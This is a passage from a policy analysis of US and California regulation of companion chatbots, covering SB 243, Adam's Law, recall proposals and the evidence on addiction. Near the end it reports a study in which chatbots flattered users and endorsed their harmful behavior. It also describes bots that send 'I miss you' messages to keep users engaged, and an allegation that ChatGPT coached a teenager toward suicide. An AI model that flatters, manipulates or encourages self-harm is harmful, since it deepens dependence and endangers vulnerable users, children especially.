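The federal government has also tried to limit what states can do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI regulation broadly. According to National Law Review, the proposal would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws that protect children. This exception would not cover state restrictions on AI therapy for adults. It might not cover a child-protection law that applies only to chatbots either,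 because it is unclear whether such a law is "generally applicable".

### Regulating by effect

In her May 2026 Brookings brief, Bernstein argues that regulators should cover companion bots because of their effects on health, whatever their makers intend. She describes three layers of harm: missing guardrails, addictive design, and damage to social skills. The second and third closely match Halpern's concerns about irregular rewards and the loss of empathic curiosity. Bernstein excludes bots used for therapy, so her proposal covers products that the FDA mostly doesn't regulate.

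Before launching a new companion, a company would have to show that it stays within guardrails and does not encourage excessive use or displace human relationships. Because many bots are already on the market, Bernstein emphasizes recalls more. Companies would report harms and patterns of use to a regulator, which could order a dangerous bot off the market until the company fixed it. Companies could do much of this through remote software updates, as carmakers already do for some recalls. She sees bills that keep minors away from companion bots as recalls too, since a company could return with a safer design.

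Halpern says this would not require expanding the FDA's authority. That claim is hard to reconcile with the definition of a device, which depends on intent, or with her statement that no agency now has the power to recall companion bots. Congress would almost certainly have to act. She leaves open whether the power should go to the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body.

The cost of review is a serious objection. Jacobson, whose product might benefit from strict standards, says in the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's excerpt of *Kids Are in Crisis. Could Chatbot Therapy Help?* that the FDA "wasn't built for these types of tools". A company can spend heavily to satisfy the agency while unregulated competitors release new versions every week. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated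 rules could discourage investment and delay patients' access. Bernstein answers that companies already collect the data a regulator would need, and that common rules would stop careful companies from losing users to careless ones. This argument fits Meta better than a small startup, which may have neither the data nor the money for a trial.

Some of the harm that worries Bernstein and Halpern would take years to appear, as children grow up with less practice at friendship. A trial before launch could rule this out only by keeping the product off the market for most of a childhood, so monitoring after launch is a more realistic way to check for harm to social skills. Approval rules are much better suited to missed suicide warnings and slot-machine rewards, which a regulator could test for within weeks.

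Strict review could also deprive some people of the only help they have. At the FDA meeting, Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute said that self-guided digital tools work for people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who receive no other treatment. John Torous, one of the advisers, questioned the weak comparison groups in many of the studies behind this claim. Even so, people who lose access to a reviewed product may turn to an unreviewed one. *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, says that any regulation must take this "digital self-medication" into account.

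Approval can also weaken accountability. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen, who favors rigorous trials, warned the advisers that a company could use the FDA's authorization to shield itself when an injured user seeks redress. Halpern complained that nobody faces consequences when a bot does harm, so a review system that made lawsuits harder would need to impose some itself.

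## Protecting minors through California's two chatbot laws

Halpern told Depresh Mode that a ban on irregular rewards was the most important rule she was asking for. In July 2025, California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) still restricted such rewards, but the legislature dropped the clause before passing the bill. A second statute, Adam's Law, followed in September 2026. It does much more for children than SB 243, but it doesn't mention irregular rewards either.

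### How irregular rewards work

B. F. Skinner and other psychologists showed in animal experiments that irregular rewards keep a habit going long after the rewards stop. A vending machine delivers every time, so someone who puts in a coin and gets nothing soon gives up. A slot machine pays out unpredictably, so the next pull might win even after a run of losses.

In a companion chatbot, the reward can be a message. *SB 243* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes bots that send inactive users unprompted messages such as "I miss you". A lonely user who cannot tell when the next message will come has a reason to keep checking. Companies can also borrow rewards from video games, such as random tokens. Halpern says companies use such engagement techniques in ways that create dependency and even addiction, especially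 among children and other vulnerable people.

It is harder to say what counts as a reward. A language model's replies vary even when the question stays the same, so an unusually tender reply among many ordinary ones might act as an unpredictable reward, though nobody designed it to. Companies could easily obey a rule against surprise notifications and tokens handed out at random, but a rule against unpredictable warmth would nearly ban the product. Halpern's proposal is too brief to show which rule she wants.

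### SB 243 from introduction to signing

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, and Halpern was among its first supporters. In a statement printed in California Globe, she called it the first bill she knew of nationally to move toward guardrails "through safety monitoring" and praised Padilla for consulting widely. She advised the state Senate on chatbots, but the sources found do not show that she drafted the bill or testified for it. Megan Garcia testified for the bill. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI bot.

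The July text would have required operators, the companies that offer the bots, to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" and anything that encouraged "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Outside auditors would have checked each company's compliance, and the company would have published a summary. At the start of each conversation and every three hours after that, every user would have seen a notice that the bot was not human.

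The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on October 13, omits the rewards clause and the audits. Companies must tell users that a bot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. They must give the three-hour reminder only to users they know are minors, and must also try to keep the bot from showing those users sexually explicit images or directly encouraging sexual conduct. For users of all ages, the law keeps the requirement for a suicide protocol that includes referral to a crisis service. It also keeps the private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for the government and recover at least $1,000 per violation if they win.

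The final floor analysis, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), confirms that Assembly amendments "significantly narrow" the bill and eliminate outside audits. The rewards clause is missing from its summary of the bill's requirements, though the analysis does not list the clause among the deletions. It still includes an objection to the clause, evidently written about an earlier draft.

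A less noticeable change affects the research Halpern wanted. The July text would have required companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a bot raised the subject itself. Starting in July 2027, the enacted law instead requires them to report how many crisis referrals they issued. A rise in referrals could mean more distress, better detection or more users, and the figures will not cover what happened to anyone afterward.

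Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, backed the bill in April 2025 but is not listed among its supporters in the September analysis. The group reportedly complained that the law had been watered down, though searches did not find the statement. The official record supports that complaint. Lobbying may explain the changes. Nguyễn (2025), in *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*, cites an advocacy group's estimate that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months opposing California's AI bills. That figure covers many bills, so it does not show why this one lost its rewards clause.

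Halpern welcomed the result anyway. In her statement for *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she wrote that she "could not be more relieved" and called the law a first step. She also criticized companies for using techniques that increase engagement, but did not mention that the law no longer restricted those techniques.

### Objections on free speech and vagueness

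The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the rewards clause restricted speech, so the state would need a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify shielding all users, "especially adults", from such rewards. It made a similar argument against the suicide protocol. It said that preventing suicide was probably a compelling interest, but that nobody could tell what a legally sufficient protocol would contain.

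In Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*, Padilla replied, "I don't see the First Amendment issue, personally." He should have taken the objection more seriously. According to the floor analysis, courts had blocked two earlier California laws, one on addictive feeds and one on designing online services for children, while lawsuits continued. He could have answered that a random token is a product feature rather than an opinion. But a message like "I miss you" is both a product feature and speech, and the July clause covered any encouragement to use the product more, for users of every age. A clause about the timing of rewards to minors would have been easier to defend.

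Industry groups led by TechNet called the definition of a companion chatbot vague. They asked whether a bot that conducts practice job interviews meets "a user's social needs". The Assembly committee's staff answered that the phrase refers to the need for friendship, romance and family, which a practice interview would not normally meet. General-purpose products are harder to classify, because one user can treat a program as a search tool and another can treat the same program as a boyfriend. The staff wanted the law to cover those products for that reason, and cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

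### What Adam's Law adds

In 2025 Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual exchanges. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), he promised to develop another bill the next year. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure. They dropped the measure after other advocates criticized its content and the decision to bypass the legislature, but lawmakers built on its framework.

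The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named for Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from Senator Steve Padilla's office, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

SB 243's protections for minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that phones and app stores will pass along app users' age brackets. For people who use a web browser, companies will probably have to follow rules that the state attorney general proposed in May, which reject a user's own statement of age. An adviser to technology companies told California Globe in 2025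 that children "always click on the box saying they are 18 or older".

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risk of physical, financial, psychological and other harms to them and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. This requirement comes closest to the safety testing Halpern called for in January 2025. But the company tests its own product and does not need anyone's approval to release it.

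The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, also sets defaults that only a parent can change. Notifications are off, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the bot does not carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.

Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a bot from manipulating a child. The bot may not claim to be conscious, human or "capable of emotion", express romantic interest, or claim a special understanding of the child. It may not encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, flatter excessively, discourage breaks, or ask for purchases as a condition of the relationship. This list is closer to Halpern's theory of empathy than anything in SB 243. It also covers what the bot itself says, while Halpern left unclear whether her advertising rule would. But a bot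 could probably still write "I'm here for you", since it wouldn't be explicitly claiming to feel anything.

Outside audits return, with the first due by January 1, 2029, and others every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, a concession to startups that will also leave many small companion apps without an audit for years. An earlier draft would have given researchers access to anonymized audit data, but the final text does not.

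Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, the default settings or the limits on what bots may say. Emotional harm qualifies only if the distress is serious.

Adam's Law replaces only the three duties that SB 243 imposed for known minors: the AI disclosure, the three-hour reminder and the measures against sexual content. The timing seems to leave a gap, because the old duties end when the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new ones don't begin until July 1.

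| Halpern's demand | SB 243 | Adam's Law (children only) |
|---|---|---|
| No claims that a bot has empathy or loves the user | Notice that the bot is AI, if a reasonable person would think it human | Bot may not claim emotions or express romantic interest; no rule on company slogans |
| No irregular rewards | Clause dropped before passage | No direct rule; notifications off by default; bot may not press a child to return often |
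| Human therapists in schools instead of bots | Nothing | Bot may not diagnose or treat a child unless it is an FDA-regulated device; no duty on schools to hire people |
| Safety testing for minors | Nothing | Company's own risk assessment before release; outside audits later |
| A handover to a person, beyond a hotline number | A referral is enough | In imminent danger, notice to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line |
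| Research on users cut off after mentioning suicide | Yearly counts of crisis referrals | Companies keep some records for three years; no access for researchers |

The notification default would limit irregular rewards by stopping most "I miss you" messages, unless a parent turned notifications back on. A random prize inside the app would go unregulated unless the company's own assessment identified it as a risk.

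The crisis rule is better than only giving a phone number, since a company may have to let the child reach the 988 crisis line directly from the app. But the company can choose to notify a linked parent instead, and nothing requires the bot to keep talking until a counselor answers. After SB 243 was signed, Garcia said that a bot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. The law does not go that far, and if companies read it that way, they could cut off users in the way Halpern feared.

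The treatment rule could do more for schools than its wording suggests, because companies will have no lawful way to supply them with a companion chatbot that treats students until the FDA authorizes its first generative AI product for mental health. The rule might also block the supervised CBT practice that Halpern accepts. The law is less likely to cover a smart journal.

### The adults Halpern also named

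In her signing statement, Halpern mentioned reports of serious harms and related deaths among older people with cognitive impairment and among people with obsessive-compulsive or delusional disorders. Adam's Law protects these adults only if a company chooses to treat every user as a child. Otherwise, only what remains of SB 243 covers them, and it serves them badly because its AI notice depends on what a *reasonable person* would believe. A man with dementia who believes an obvious chatbot is his late wife has no right to a reminder, because a reasonable person would not make that mistake.

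Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* argues that most users already know they are talking to a machine, so reminding them is not the most effective way to prevent isolation or harm. It notes that state laws on AI companions typically apply other design limits only to minors. The July text's ban on irregular rewards for all users would have helped these adults more than a notice does.

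### Is social media a good guide to the risk?

In her signing statement, Halpern argues for public action. She cites "solid evidence" that social media addiction significantly raised the risk of suicide among minors as a population, and says companion chatbots "appear to be equally or even more addictive".

The first claim has some support, but the evidence is too contested to call "solid". In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed more than 4,000 American children from about the age of ten. Those whose social media use became increasingly compulsive had roughly twice the risk of suicidal behavior as those with little compulsive use. Total screen time at the start did not predict that risk. But unhappy children may turn to their phones, and a difference between individuals does not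 show that social media raised the rate for a whole generation. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the research did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level.

The second claim is weaker. Searches found no study that measured addiction to both products on the same scale. Assembly staff cited an average of about two hours a day for Character.AI users, comparable to TikTok, but hours are a poor measure of addiction if Xiao and colleagues are right.

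In the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice styles, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The trial linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence, but this link is a correlation because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum. OpenAI's separate analysis, by Phang and colleagues (2025), covered more than three million conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. It found emotional use concentrated in a small group, which fits Halpern's concern for vulnerable people better than a claim about the whole population.

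Most of the evidence about minors measures how many use chatbots. The Assembly committee's 2026 analysis reports that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% use them daily. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) describes a survey in which 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for mental-health advice. Neither figure measures addiction or harm. Some users also report benefits. In a study of US college students cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, 63% credited AI companions with reducing their loneliness or anxiety, though such reports cannot show what would have happened without the bot.

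A 2026 study by Stanford computer scientists, which the Assembly analysis also describes, offers better evidence of how dependence might start. Chatbots endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering bot made participants less willing to repair a conflict, and users of such bots trusted them more and wanted to use them again. These findings support the limit on flattery in Adam's Law better than the comparison with social media does, though they do not show that anyone became addicted.

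The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, rejects the comparison as a basis for law. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) points out that people voiced the same fears of addiction about television, video games and social media, and objects that many state bills consider only the risks of AI companions. It also criticizes a New York bill with a rewards clause almost identical to California's. The history is a fair warning against panic, but even if the earlier fears were unfounded, the fears about AI companions could still be justified, and researchers still disagree about social media.

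ITIF's position on children is closer to Halpern's than this suggests. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) favors parental controls, including a way to turn off rewards. It also says that random tokens and timed rewards exploit children's inability to see that someone is manipulating them into spending more time or money. Neither California law covers such rewards, but two federal bills do. The CHATBOT Act would let parents disable rewards and other incentives to maximize engagement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). A stricter bill, described in the Office of Rep. Balint's *Addictive Design Act*, would forbid companies to give minors access to any chatbot with addictive design features.
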